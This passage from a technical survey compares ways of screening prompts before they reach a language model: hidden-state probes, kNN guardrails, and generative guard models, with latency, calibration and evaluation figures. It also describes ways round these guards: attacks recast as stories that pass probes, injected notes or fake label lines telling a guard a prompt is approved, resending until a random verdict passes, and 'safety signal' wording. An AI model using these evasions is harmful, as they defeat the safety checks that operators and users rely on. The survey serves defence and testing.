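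Even a change to the system prompt is a reason to test a probe again, because it changes the hidden states the probe reads. Saglam and colleagues added one sentence of about 15 tokens, asking the model to reason step by step, to questions from three benchmarks. A linear classifier could then distinguish the hidden states of questions with the sentence from those of questions without it. This doesn't prove that a new system prompt would make a safety probe fail.

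### A probe on a separate small model

An operator can avoid most of this dependence by running the probe on a small model used only for screening. The gateway feeds the prompt to the small model, classifies the hidden states, and calls the target only if the prompt passes. The check then happens before the target reads the prompt, and it works with any target.

Llorente-Saguer estimates that activation-based detection adds about 4 milliseconds to a pass that is already running. A standalone probe also requires an extra pass. A model with 0.5 billion parameters needs about 1 billion operations per token, estimated at two operations per parameter for each token. That is thousands of times more than a linear probe needs, but an eighth of what the 4-billion-parameter classifier needs.

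A probe does not need the whole forward pass. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) found that middle layers usually gave better classification results than the final layer. They therefore propose removing every layer above the best one and using the rest only to produce hidden states. The best layer of the Qwen model in Llorente-Saguer's test was the 12th of 24, so this would remove about half of the computation in its layers.

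This approach resembles a shallow classifier on frozen embeddings, with a truncated language model in place of the embedding model. It shares advantages such as quick retraining on very few examples. Sawtell and colleagues fitted a linear classifier with 897 trainable parameters to hidden states from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On their test of harmful content, the classifier outperformed GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, after 15 training examples and reached an F1 of 0.95 with more.

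That comparison is less impressive than it looks because, as in Reflex-Guard's training data, each label came from a single dataset (SALAD for unsafe prompts, LMSYS-Chat-1M for safe ones). The classifier could have learned to tell the two datasets apart, while GPT-4o had no training examples to learn that from. The experiment supports the use of middle layers, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on a real service.

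Llorente-Saguer's experiment is more convincing because he held out two harmful datasets and one harmless one from fitting. The probes separated both held-out harmful sets from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from the safe half of XSTest with an AUROC of about 0.98. The probed models had 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, so they could run as standalone gateways. On the same prompts, two generative guards with 7 and 8 billion parameters detected more harmful prompts than the probes did.

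A small model may also fail to understand a prompt that the target model understands. If a user writes a harmful request in a cipher that only the larger model can decode, the small model's hidden states may contain little evidence that the request is harmful. The operator should therefore test the probe on encoded and translated prompts, especially when the target is much more capable than the probed model.

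### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed test of probes on a commercial model. They trained probes on hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, a subject they chose partly because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate security work and ordinary programming. The study tests the probes on prompts, including earlier turns of a conversation, but not on answers.

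The training data consisted of short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The test data added prompts of up to about a million tokens, known jailbreaks, and prompts from automated red-teaming. In the red-teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story. The team made the long attacks by putting a harmful request before, after or between large collections of code. The long harmless prompts had the same structure and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

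For each design, Kramár and colleagues trained probes from 100 random starting points, then used validation data to choose the best one and set its threshold. They selected the rolling-means probe for further experiments. The table compares it with the simpler designs, with an attention probe whose training data also included long prompts, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. "Security" means harmless prompts about security that resemble attacks.

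| | Mean linear | Attention | Selected rolling | Attention, long training | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 1.17% | 0.7% |
| Security, short | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 7.04% | 14.09% |
| Security, multi-turn | 8.20% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 4.92% | 19.67% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | | |
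| Short | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 9.40% | 8.58% |
| Long | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 1.34% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 29.34% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 3.33% | 8.74% |
| Automated red-teaming | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 35.50% | 20.65% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.38% | 2.04% |

The dilution in the numerical example also occurred with the long attacks. The mean linear probe missed nearly all of them, and the attention probe missed seven out of eight. The selected probe missed 3.03%, although its training data contained no long prompts. Its false-positive rate on long harmless prompts was 1.23%, but other designs that take a maximum had much higher rates. A linear probe that used the highest value of a moving average missed 1.73% of long attacks but flagged 13.55% of the long harmless prompts and 75.41% of the harmless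 multi-turn conversations about security.

Adding long prompts to the training data also solved the problem for the attention probe, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold. The hidden states of so many million-token prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the system has to keep moving data in and out. An operator whose service accepts prompts of only a few thousand tokens would see a much smaller increase and could reasonably choose this approach.

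Neither remedy did much for the automated red-teaming prompts. The selected probe missed 42.46% of them, about twice as many as Flash. An outside attacker can't see the hidden states but can change them by changing the prompt, although Khatri and colleagues describe them as a signal such an attacker can't reach. Rewriting attacks as stories got many of them past the probe without any access to the model's internals. If the target's weights are public, an attacker can also search for prompts whose hidden states look harmless.

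### How the weighted error works

The last row of the table combines nine error rates into one:

weighted error = Σᵢ wᵢ eᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

where eᵢ is the error rate on test set i. Kramár and colleagues state the weights as 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 2 for false positives on harmless security prompts and 5 for missed attacks. Real attacks are rare, so even a low false-positive rate on ordinary traffic affects many users. The team considers occasional false alarms on prompts that resemble attacks acceptable.

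The printed totals don't follow from those weights. With a weight of 5 on missed attacks, the selected probe's error would be 4.2% and Flash's 3.1%. A weight of 2 reproduces the printed values to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Flash has the lower error with either weight, but the error rates on the separate test sets are safer to use than the totals.

Under both sets of weights, the two test sets of ordinary traffic account for at least 78% of the total, so a probe can miss two-fifths of the red-teaming prompts and still have a weighted error below 3%. A plain average of those five rows is more informative for an operator who cares mainly about missed attacks. That average is 16.5% for the selected probe and 11.5% for Flash.

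Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models they tested, but their table lists its weighted error as 2.50%, higher than the 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The uncertainty ranges are wide, so the results support calling the probes roughly comparable to the language models on this measure. The difference in cost is much clearer, with the probes costing less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers, so the team also tested them as the first stage of a cascade.

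### Reference prompts that are too short

Long prompts are also a problem for probes that use only the last token. kNNGuard, a guardrail that needs no training, stores hidden states for a reference bank of 50 allowed and 50 forbidden prompts and classifies a new prompt by its nearest neighbours in the bank. A second part does the same with embeddings from a small sentence encoder, and a rule combines the two scores.

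In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) tested kNNGuard on prompts from Aegis 2.0 with two models of about 4 billion parameters. With a bank of short prompts, the average AUROC of kNNGuard's hidden-state part fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.682 on medium-length prompts and 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, where random guessing would score 0.5.

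Ronchetti gives three explanations. The last token's hidden state shifts as prompts get longer, so a long prompt has no close neighbours among short ones. A single vector can't preserve every detail of a long text. The sentence encoder also cuts off everything after 256 tokens. The next table gives the AUROC on long prompts for several remedies, averaged over the two models. Each of the last two rows adds a change to the row above it.

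| Setup | Hidden states | Embeddings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reference prompts only | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Short and long prompts in one bank | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate bank for prompts over 256 tokens | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| With an encoder that accepts long texts | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| With scores for separate windows | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

The separate bank is easy to adopt because the gateway only has to count tokens and choose a bank. It leaves results on short prompts unchanged, whereas mixing short and long prompts in one bank made those results slightly worse. Window scoring scores the hidden state at every 256th token and averages the two highest scores. It needs no extra pass through the model because prefill already computes those hidden states.

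Yet the best hidden-state result, 0.828, is below the 0.894 that the small sentence encoder achieved on the first 256 tokens. The encoder does well with only the beginning because the harmful subject matter runs through the whole text of the test prompts. Ronchetti found that chunks from the beginning, middle and end were about equally informative. The encoder would miss a harmful request that an attacker placed after token 256, and this test can't measure how often that would happen.

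The evidence for the shift in hidden states is also indirect. Ronchetti measured it on a different dataset, which covers false statements in answers to questions. On the Qwen model, the similarity between the average harmless reference prompt and the average harmless test prompt fell from 0.84 for short texts to 0.18 for medium ones, then rose slightly to 0.26 for long ones. If length alone were responsible, the similarity would probably have kept falling. All the short reference prompts came from just one of the dataset's six sources, so differences in subject and format may account for part of the fall.

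### Length and position as shortcuts

Ronchetti cites Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, for the shift in hidden states. Their main result is that length can also mislead a probe, which can learn to detect length instead of the attack. They studied agents in simulated banking, office, messaging and travel applications. The attacks were instructions hidden in the text that the agents' tools returned.

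Researchers usually train such probes on conversations that contain an attack. The moment after the agent reads the injected text is a positive example, and the other moments are negative examples. Positive examples therefore tend to occur at particular points in the conversation and to follow longer tool responses. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a classifier to seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three describing text lengths. In applications that were also in the training data, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and the probes had 0.97 to 1.00. The usual test could therefore barely distinguish the probes from a classifier with no access to the wording or the hidden states.

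To remove the shortcuts, Kale and Vishwanath added matched negatives to the training data, including the same moment of the same conversation without the injection, and harmless notices formatted like the attack. They also added attacks in plain text, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. The table shows the effect for the same type of classifier at a threshold of 0.5, and each figure is the median of six models.

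| | Known applications: usual data | Known: matched data | New applications: usual data | New: matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags same conversation without the attack | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Flags harmless notice in attack formatting | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Flags harmless instruction to a person | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Catches attack in plain text | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

The new data removed most of the false alarms in known applications and barely reduced recall there. In new applications, however, the probe missed many more plain-text attacks at the same threshold. Part of that loss comes from the threshold, since the probe's scores were lower overall in new applications. Even when each probe had its own threshold, the benefit in new applications varied by model.

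These experiments concern tool responses, but a probe in a prompt gateway can learn the same shortcut if most of its long training prompts are attacks. The builder can prevent this by training the probe on both each long attack and the same document without the harmful request. Testing on similar pairs, with documents of several lengths and the request at the beginning, middle and end, will show whether the probe responds to the request or to the surrounding document.

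## Asking a generative guard for a verdict

A generative guard writes its verdict as text. It is usually separate from the target, so it can finish before the target reads the prompt. Unlike the other three designs, it can take the operator's rules as input and explain its verdict in words. Each token it writes takes time, but a guard that writes very few can be fast.

### One call, from template to verdict

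Suppose a user asks, "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" The gateway first places the question in a template. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, print the one they used in experiments at NVIDIA. It begins with a statement that the model is a classifier of conversations between people and language models. It then has slots for the taxonomy (the list of forbidden categories), the user's prompt and the target's answer. A prompt gateway leaves the answer slot empty. The template ends with the labels the model may write and their format.

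The taxonomy can be long. The Aegis 2.0 taxonomy, which Sreedhar and colleagues also used for training, has 22 categories, including "Violence", "Malware", "Unauthorized Advice" and "Needs Caution".

The guard then runs a prefill over the completed template. The instructions and taxonomy come before the user's prompt and are the same in every call, so the serving software can store and reuse their key-value cache. The production guard for agents described in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) does this, so each prefill mostly covers new text. Anything after the prompt, such as the output format in the template above, needs processing every time because its hidden states depend on the prompt.

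After prefill, the guard writes its verdict. Meta's Llama Guard models write "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a category. Sreedhar and colleagues trained guards that write separate labels for the prompt, the answer and whether the answer is a refusal. Ordinary code then looks for one of the expected labels in the text, and the gateway passes or blocks the prompt.

### A score from the first token

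The word "unsafe" alone gives the operator no threshold to adjust. But before a language model writes a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues take the logits of the two label tokens and convert them into a probability:

p = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe))

If z_unsafe is 3.4 and z_safe is 1.2, p is 0.90. A two-class encoder guard uses the same formula, but here the scores come from the model's vocabulary instead of a new layer. If the output format puts fixed words before the label, the gateway can insert those words itself and use the logits for the next token.

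The logits for the first output token are available at the end of prefill, so a gateway that needs only the score can skip decoding.

When an API doesn't return logits, an operator can ask the model to state its confidence. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) did this with general-purpose models at GovTech, a Singaporean government agency. Each verdict comes with high, medium or low confidence, and the gateway maps the six combinations of verdict and confidence to scores from 0 for a high-confidence "safe" to 1 for a high-confidence "attack".

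A score with only six possible values allows few thresholds. If 3% of harmless prompts get the top score, the only way to keep the false-positive rate to 1% is to flag nothing. *ConformalGuard* (2026) found that scores from language models without task-specific training also took only a few distinct values.

Scores from label tokens are finer-grained than a bare verdict, but they are often poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues tested six guards on seven sets of prompts and found average calibration errors ranging from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On WildGuardTest, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%.

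Those guards date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem has persisted. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the newer Qwen3Guard was one of the strongest classifiers in its comparison, yet had less reliable confidence estimates. Qwen3Guard was also wrong with a confidence above 90% substantially more often than the paper's own guard. If an operator sends only uncertain prompts for a closer check, the prompts behind these confident errors would never get one.

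Two inexpensive corrections are available. Temperature scaling divides the difference between the two logits by a number T, which the operator fits on labelled prompts. With T = 2, the difference of 2.2 in the example becomes 1.1 and p falls from 0.90 to 0.75. Contextual calibration needs no labels. As *UniGuard* (2026) explains, the operator gives the guard an input without content, such as "N/A", to find out which label it favours by default, then rescales real predictions to cancel that bias. If the guard assigns "unsafe" a probability of 0.20 on "N/A", for example, a real prompt's score of 0.45 becomes

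(0.45 / 0.20) / (0.45 / 0.20 + 0.55 / 0.80) = 0.77

Liu and colleagues found contextual calibration particularly effective for prompts. However, neither correction changes the order of the scores, so AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate stay the same. Improving those requires changing the model. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes training guards to give paraphrases consistent scores. The training also calibrated the guards about as well as temperature scaling did, or better.

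### The cost of each written token

The delay of a generative guard is approximately

delay = P + n × t

where P is the time for prefill and fixed overheads, n is the number of tokens the guard writes and t is the time per token. Strictly, prefill already produces the first token, so only n − 1 tokens need a further pass, but the difference matters only for very short verdicts.

Measurements from two guards are enough to estimate P and t if the guards have the same base model and run on the same system. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, list 29 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3 8B, which wrote 3.10 tokens on average, and 244 milliseconds for Roblox Guard 1.0, which wrote 54.41. These figures give

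t = (244 − 29) / (54.41 − 3.10) = 4.2 ms

P = 29 − 3.10 × 4.19 = 16 ms

This estimate is only illustrative. *REALGUARD* doesn't state these two guards' base models, the GPU or the serving software, so the match is unconfirmed. Applying the estimate to other 8-billion-parameter guards in the same comparison shows how reliable it is.

| Guard | Tokens written | Estimated delay | Listed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
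| YuFeng-XGuard, verdict only | 1.34 | 22 ms | 34 ms |
| ThinkGuard, verdict only | 7.39 | 47 ms | 38 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 12.48 | 68 ms | 64 ms |
| GuardReasoner | 285.20 | 1,211 ms | 792 ms |

The estimate is roughly right for short verdicts but about 50% too high for GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before the labels.

The paper also contains a better-matched pair. As a control, Liu, Li and colleagues continued training GuardReasoner on labels alone, so that it stopped writing its reasoning. The two versions have the same architecture, so they differ mainly in the number of tokens they generate. The last two columns below are calculated from the listed delays.

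| Parameters | Labels only | With written reasoning | Time per token | Prefill and overheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29 ms, 15 tokens | 425 ms, 279 tokens | 1.5 ms | 7 ms |
| 3 billion | 50 ms, 15 tokens | 622 ms, 284 tokens | 2.1 ms | 18 ms |
| 8 billion | 68 ms, 15 tokens | 792 ms, 285 tokens | 2.7 ms | 27 ms |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, decoding accounts for about 60% of the delay when the guard writes 15 tokens and 97% when it writes 285. Decoding takes as long as prefill when the guard writes about ten tokens by this estimate, or about four by the first estimate.

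The prefill figures are less certain than the times per token. A third version with 8 billion parameters took one or two extra steps per prompt but finished 11 milliseconds sooner than the labels-only version, so the prefill figure could easily be off by 10 milliseconds or more.

### Whether decoding makes generative guards slow

In COGNIT-Guard, Chen argues that many generative guards are much slower than encoders because they generate their labels with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. He puts the latency of Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma at about 200 to 600 milliseconds. But his experiments included no generative guards, and he doesn't explain how he arrived at that range.

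The largest model, CLM-8B, has 8 billion parameters and took 46 milliseconds to process one prompt without decoding anything. That is about twice as long as the 322-million-parameter encoder, which took 22 milliseconds.

The delays in *REALGUARD* are much shorter than Chen's range, at 29 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3 and 74 for WildGuard. However, these are times "per input at batch size 8", and a user would probably wait longer. To write one token, a model with 8 billion parameters has to read all its weights from memory, which is 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Reading them every 2.7 milliseconds would take about 6 terabytes per second, three times what an A100 can deliver. Unless the team used a much faster GPU, the listed times are probably the time for a whole batch divided by eight.

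If so, a user whose prompt was in the batch would wait up to eight times as long, or about 590 milliseconds for WildGuard. This would fit the 744 milliseconds that Minko and colleagues measured for WildGuard on an A100. Chen's range is therefore plausible for a guard like WildGuard, which writes about 21 tokens, but too high for generative guards in general. YuFeng-XGuard, for example, writes one or two tokens before its optional explanation and took only 51 milliseconds in the same test.

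*Persona Guardrail* describes a fast generative guard that writes a single token, "allow" or "block", so most of the delay comes from prefill. At 5 to 50 requests per second, the median delay was 19 to 25 milliseconds and the 90th percentile was 57 to 61. The 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds as traffic increased. These figures come from a serving system built for this workload, which reduced the delay by about 30% compared with the general-purpose system it replaced.

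For guards that reason, decoding is the main cause of the delay. Sreedhar and colleagues report an average of 19 milliseconds per sample for a guard that writes only labels. Reasoning limited to one sentence, about 15 tokens, raised the average by 34.9%, to about 26 milliseconds. Unrestricted reasoning, about 300 tokens long, raised it by 170.7%, to about 51 milliseconds.

These percentages reflect the amount of computation better than waiting time. The team used eight A100s and a serving system that processes many prompts together. An extra 32 milliseconds for 300 tokens is about 0.1 milliseconds per token, far too fast for one prompt on one A100. A single user would see a larger relative increase, because the guard must generate the tokens of a verdict one after another. In *REALGUARD*, which used smaller batches, written reasoning multiplied the delay of the 8-billion-parameter model by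 nearly 12.

Decoding therefore explains why guards that reason are slow, and partly explains why guards that write a dozen or more tokens in a fixed format are. For guards that write one to three tokens, model size and prompt length affect speed at least as much. Before replacing a slow guard with an encoder, an operator should count the tokens the guard writes and remove any that the gateway doesn't use. For example, a gateway that screens only prompts doesn't need labels for refusals and answers.

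### Changing the policy without retraining

The main benefit of using a language model as a guard is that an operator can change the rules by editing text. According to Le and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard compares inputs with a developer-supplied taxonomy and writes a rationale. Llama Guard also accepts custom taxonomies. To add a category to an encoder guard with fixed output classes, the operator would have to collect examples and retrain the guard.

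Run-time policies are most useful when a service's rules differ from the usual ones. Sreedhar and colleagues tested guards on two benchmarks with such rules. DynaGuardrail includes policies that forbid content such as financial or tax advice. CoSA includes settings where the usual rules don't apply, such as a game that involves slurs or legal work that involves graphic descriptions. Its policies can contradict the taxonomy that a guard learned in training.

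WildGuard, whose template doesn't include the policy, had an average F1 of 0.69 on these benchmarks. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and no safety fine-tuning scored 0.79. Fine-tuning the same model to write safety labels raised its score to 0.85, so a guard trained on one taxonomy can still apply another.

Training a guard to follow supplied rules helped further. Sreedhar and colleagues expanded a reasoning guard's training data with dialogues that included instructions about which topics a chatbot may discuss, and the guard's F1 on custom policies rose from 0.871 to 0.893.

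A policy supplied at run time also makes the prefill longer. Caching avoids most of the extra computation if all users share the same policy. A company that screens prompts for many customers, each with a different policy, must cache each policy separately.

### Categories and written reasons

A named category lets the operator handle each kind of prompt differently, for example by blocking requests about weapons but showing a helpline to users who mention self-harm. An encoder can also return categories, as GLiNER Guard does, so this benefit doesn't require generation.

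A generative guard can give written reasons for its verdict, which are harder to get from a shallow classifier or a hidden-state probe. These reasons can help a reviewer handle a complaint or find an ambiguous rule. But Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) point out in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* that a model's reasoning can sound plausible without reflecting the basis of its decision. Their guard, ARBITER, also cites specific words or phrases as the reason for an "unsafe" verdict. This makes the explanation easier to test, because a researcher can check whether the verdict depends on those words.

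ThinkGuard and YuFeng-XGuard write the label first and explain it only if asked, so the explanation doesn't delay the verdict. *REALGUARD* measured 34 milliseconds for YuFeng-XGuard's verdict and another 1,159 for its explanation. A gateway could act on the label at once and request explanations only for blocked prompts. But an explanation written after the label can't improve the label.

### Whether reasoning improves the verdict

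Sreedhar and colleagues trained the same models to give labels directly, after one sentence of reasoning, or after reasoning of any length. They also trained a dual-mode version on examples half with reasoning and half without, and ran it in both modes. The table gives average F1 on prompts from five safety benchmarks and on the custom policies.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: prompts | Llama: custom policies | Gemma 3 4B: prompts | Gemma: custom policies |
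|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.834 | 0.845 | 0.808 | 0.831 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 0.842 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.840 |
| Full reasoning | 0.846 | 0.878 | 0.835 | 0.834 |
| Dual-mode, run without reasoning | 0.849 | 0.855 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Dual-mode, run with reasoning | 0.848 | 0.868 | 0.833 | 0.835 |

Full reasoning raised the Llama guard's average F1 on prompts by only 1.2 points. F1 rose from 0.724 to 0.793 on OpenAI's moderation set but fell slightly across the other four sets combined. The dual-mode Llama guard did just as well without reasoning, so the benefit may come from training on reasoning. The dual-mode Gemma guard kept about half of the gain when run without reasoning.

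Sreedhar and colleagues find reasoning most worthwhile for custom policies, where full reasoning raised the Llama guard's score by 3.3 points. They recommend running a dual-mode guard without reasoning by default and turning reasoning on when the policy changes. The Gemma results give little support for turning it on. Full reasoning raised Gemma's average on custom policies by only 0.3 points, and its F1 on the rule against tax advice fell from 0.874 to 0.745.

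The controls in *REALGUARD* also suggest that reasoning adds little when the guard classifies prompts. Liu, Li and colleagues trained GuardReasoner further, either with written reasoning or on labels alone. The next table shows the weighted F1 on prompts from six benchmarks, with the paper's own method, RealGuard, in the last row.

| | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
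| Original GuardReasoner | 77.6 | 80.8 | 81.0 |
| Further training with written reasoning | 78.5 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Further training on labels alone | 78.2 | 81.3 | 81.6 |
| RealGuard, with latent reasoning | 79.2 | 81.2 | 83.6 |

The labels-only guard scored slightly higher than the original at all three sizes. At the two larger sizes, it also scored about a point higher than the guard that had further training with reasoning, but at the smallest it scored slightly lower. All versions had already learned from written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning is useless in training.

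*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested guards that accept images as well as text. On text prompts, a guard without reasoning came within about a point of the reasoning guard's F1. Only 2.5% of the reasoning guard's verdicts on text changed when Na had it write its reasoning again, and the length of the reasoning was almost unrelated to whether the verdict was right. Both results suggest that the verdict depends little on the particular reasoning the guard writes.

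Together, these experiments offer little support for using reasoning on every prompt when an operator's policy is fixed. But reasoning may reduce the amount of labelled data needed for training. In the study by Sreedhar and colleagues, a guard trained on 5,000 examples with reasoning matched one trained on the full set. Someone with few labelled prompts could therefore train with reasoning, then test whether the guard still needs it in use.

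### Reasoning in hidden states

Another way to save tokens is latent reasoning, in which the model takes extra steps without writing words. Normally, a language model turns its last hidden state into a token, which becomes the next input. In latent reasoning, the model feeds the hidden state itself back instead. Each step takes about as long as writing a token, but the state can hold more information than a single word.

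RealGuard learns this in three stages. The training data starts with written reasoning about the prompt, whether the target refused, and the target's answer. The first stage replaces the reasoning about the prompt with a hidden state, and the next two stages do the same for the other two parts. The model still has to predict the remaining text and the correct labels, which trains it to put useful information into the hidden states.

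During inference, the model computes the probability of its end-of-reasoning marker after each step. It stops when the probability exceeds 0.7, or after six steps. The 8-billion-parameter version took 1.61 steps on average and needed 57 milliseconds per input, compared with 792 for GuardReasoner.

RealGuard thus removes nearly all of the delay, but so does training on labels alone. On prompts, latent reasoning scored 1.0 point higher than the labels-only control at the smallest size, 0.1 lower at the middle size and 2.1 higher at the largest. The 2.1-point gain may be partly luck, because the table reports a single run. Three runs at that size averaged 82.8, 1.3 points above the control.

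GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, still did better than RealGuard on some disguised attacks. On 3,095 adversarial examples, its F1 was 93.6 with 8 billion parameters, compared with 92.6 for RealGuard. With 1 billion parameters, the scores were 92.0 and 89.2, and with 3 billion they were nearly equal. An operator who expects many jailbreaks should compare the two on attacks before choosing the faster one.

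*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) replaced ARBITER's written reasoning with latent reasoning. The new guard had a higher F1 in six of nine comparisons, including four of the six on datasets it had not been trained on. This supports the finding that a guard can stop writing out its reasoning without becoming less accurate, though *REALGUARD*'s labels-only control suggests that some guards don't need latent reasoning either.

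Reviewers can't read latent reasoning, so Liu, Li and colleagues trained a second model to write explanations from the conversation and the hidden states. With the largest guard, this takes another 245 milliseconds, but only when someone asks for an explanation. A language model judged 88% of the explanations acceptable. Acceptable explanations can still accompany wrong verdicts. In one example, a user misspelt the name of the heart drug digoxin when asking whether it was fatal, and the chatbot said it was not. RealGuard labelled the answer harmless, with an explanation describing it as factual.

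### Missing and unstable verdicts

A generative guard can fail to return a verdict if its token limit is too low. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested three reasoning models as judges on 50 attacks and 50 harmless prompts. With a limit of 16 tokens, the models used all of them on internal reasoning and returned empty answers. With a limit of 500, they classified the prompts almost perfectly.

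Every answer in the first test was empty, so the gateway's default would have decided the outcome. Treating empty answers as safe would have let all 50 attacks through, while treating them as unsafe would have blocked all 50 harmless prompts. Operators should record missing verdicts separately and either retry them with a higher limit or send them to another classifier. A sudden rise in missing verdicts may mean that the model or template has changed.

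Constrained decoding prevents some of these failures. When the model reaches the label, the software allows only the tokens for "safe" and "unsafe". Islam and colleagues also limit the reasoning before the verdict to fixed budgets. These steps guarantee a label that the gateway can parse, but the label may still be wrong.

The same prompt can also get different verdicts if the guard chooses its tokens partly at random. Sreedhar and colleagues had a reasoning guard classify each of their training prompts four times. The guard was right all four times on 85% of the prompts and gave both right and wrong verdicts on some of the rest. An attacker could keep resending a prompt until it passes. Always choosing the most probable token removes most of the variation, and so does using the first-token score of a guard that doesn't reason.

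### Instructions addressed to the guard

A generative guard is itself vulnerable to prompt injection because, as Le and colleagues explain, a language model receives instructions and untrusted text in one stream of tokens. A user could follow a harmful request with a note telling the safety reviewer that the request has already been approved, or with a line in the guard's own output format that labels the prompt harmless.

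Fine-tuning a guard to write only labels probably makes it less likely to follow such text than a general-purpose model is, but it may not be immune. An operator can test this by adding these lines to harmful prompts that the guard already catches and counting how many verdicts change. Some of the added lines should use the guard's real label format, because anyone can look it up if the guard is public.

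### Small changes to the policy

A policy written in ordinary language is also open to interpretation, and small differences in how a request is worded can change who gets blocked. The policy that Le and colleagues wrote for their judge flags a request to "explain how phishing works" but permits one to "explain how to identify phishing emails". The second request contains what they call a safety signal, a word such as "identify" or "mitigate" that suggests a defensive purpose. The policy blocks a curious student who makes the first request and may let through an attacker who makes the second.

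Deciding what to do with borderline prompts can matter more than adding reasoning. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". In *REALGUARD*'s tests of the 8-billion-parameter version, counting controversial prompts as unsafe gave a recall of 94.9% and an F1 of 76.5. Counting them as safe lowered recall to 78.0% but raised F1 to 83.7. This 7.2-point difference, from the same guard output, is far larger than the average F1 gain from adding reasoning to prompt classification.

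The operator should therefore treat the policy as part of the classifier and, after every edit, rerun the test sets, including harmless prompts close to the rule that changed. If the gateway uses a score, the operator should also check the score's threshold.

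## Comparing detection on the same prompts

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of harmful prompts in a test by Llorente-Saguer and 29% of jailbreaks in one by Fomin. It caught 22% of harmful prompts in Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025). Its false-positive rate was between 1% and 3% in all three tests, so most of the difference in detection comes from the prompts. Llorente-Saguer used direct requests, while three-quarters of Young's harmful prompts came from collections of jailbreaks. Two classifiers' scores are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same test.

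### Requirements for a fair test

A comparison should test every classifier on the same prompts with the same labels. It should also report results for each type of prompt, because a jailbreak detector will look useless on requests for dangerous help that don't use a jailbreak.

The test prompts should not appear in any classifier's training data. If that data is public, testers can search it for exact copies and close paraphrases. If it isn't, writing new prompts is the safest option. Testers who train a classifier themselves should hold out whole datasets.

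Recall should be compared at the same false-positive rate. Some guards return only a label and have no threshold to adjust. For these, Fomin measures the guard's false-positive rate and moves the other classifier's threshold until the two rates match.

Measuring a low false-positive rate precisely requires many harmless prompts. If a classifier flags 2 of 250 harmless prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. If it flags 50 of 5,000, the interval runs from 0.8% to 1.3%.

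Recall needs an interval too, but comparing two separate intervals wastes information. Suppose guard A catches 180 of 200 harmful prompts and guard B catches 170. Their intervals, 85–93% and 79–89%, overlap. Since both guards classified the same prompts, the tester can look only at those where they disagreed. McNemar's test, which Young uses, computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b is the number of prompts that only A got right and c the number that only B got right. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If b is 12 and c is 2, χ² is 7.1, so A is probably better. If b is 30 and c is 20, χ² is only 2.0, and the same ten-prompt lead could easily be luck.

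For speed, *SoK* defines two measures, each of which compares the whole system with the target model alone:

extra delay = average response time with the guardrail − average response time without it

memory overhead = peak GPU memory with the guardrail − peak GPU memory without it

All classifiers should run on the same type of GPU. Artificial Analysis sent each model 20 unrecorded warm-up requests, then timed 450 prompts one at a time. This measures how long a lone user waits, so an operator also needs a test under realistic load.

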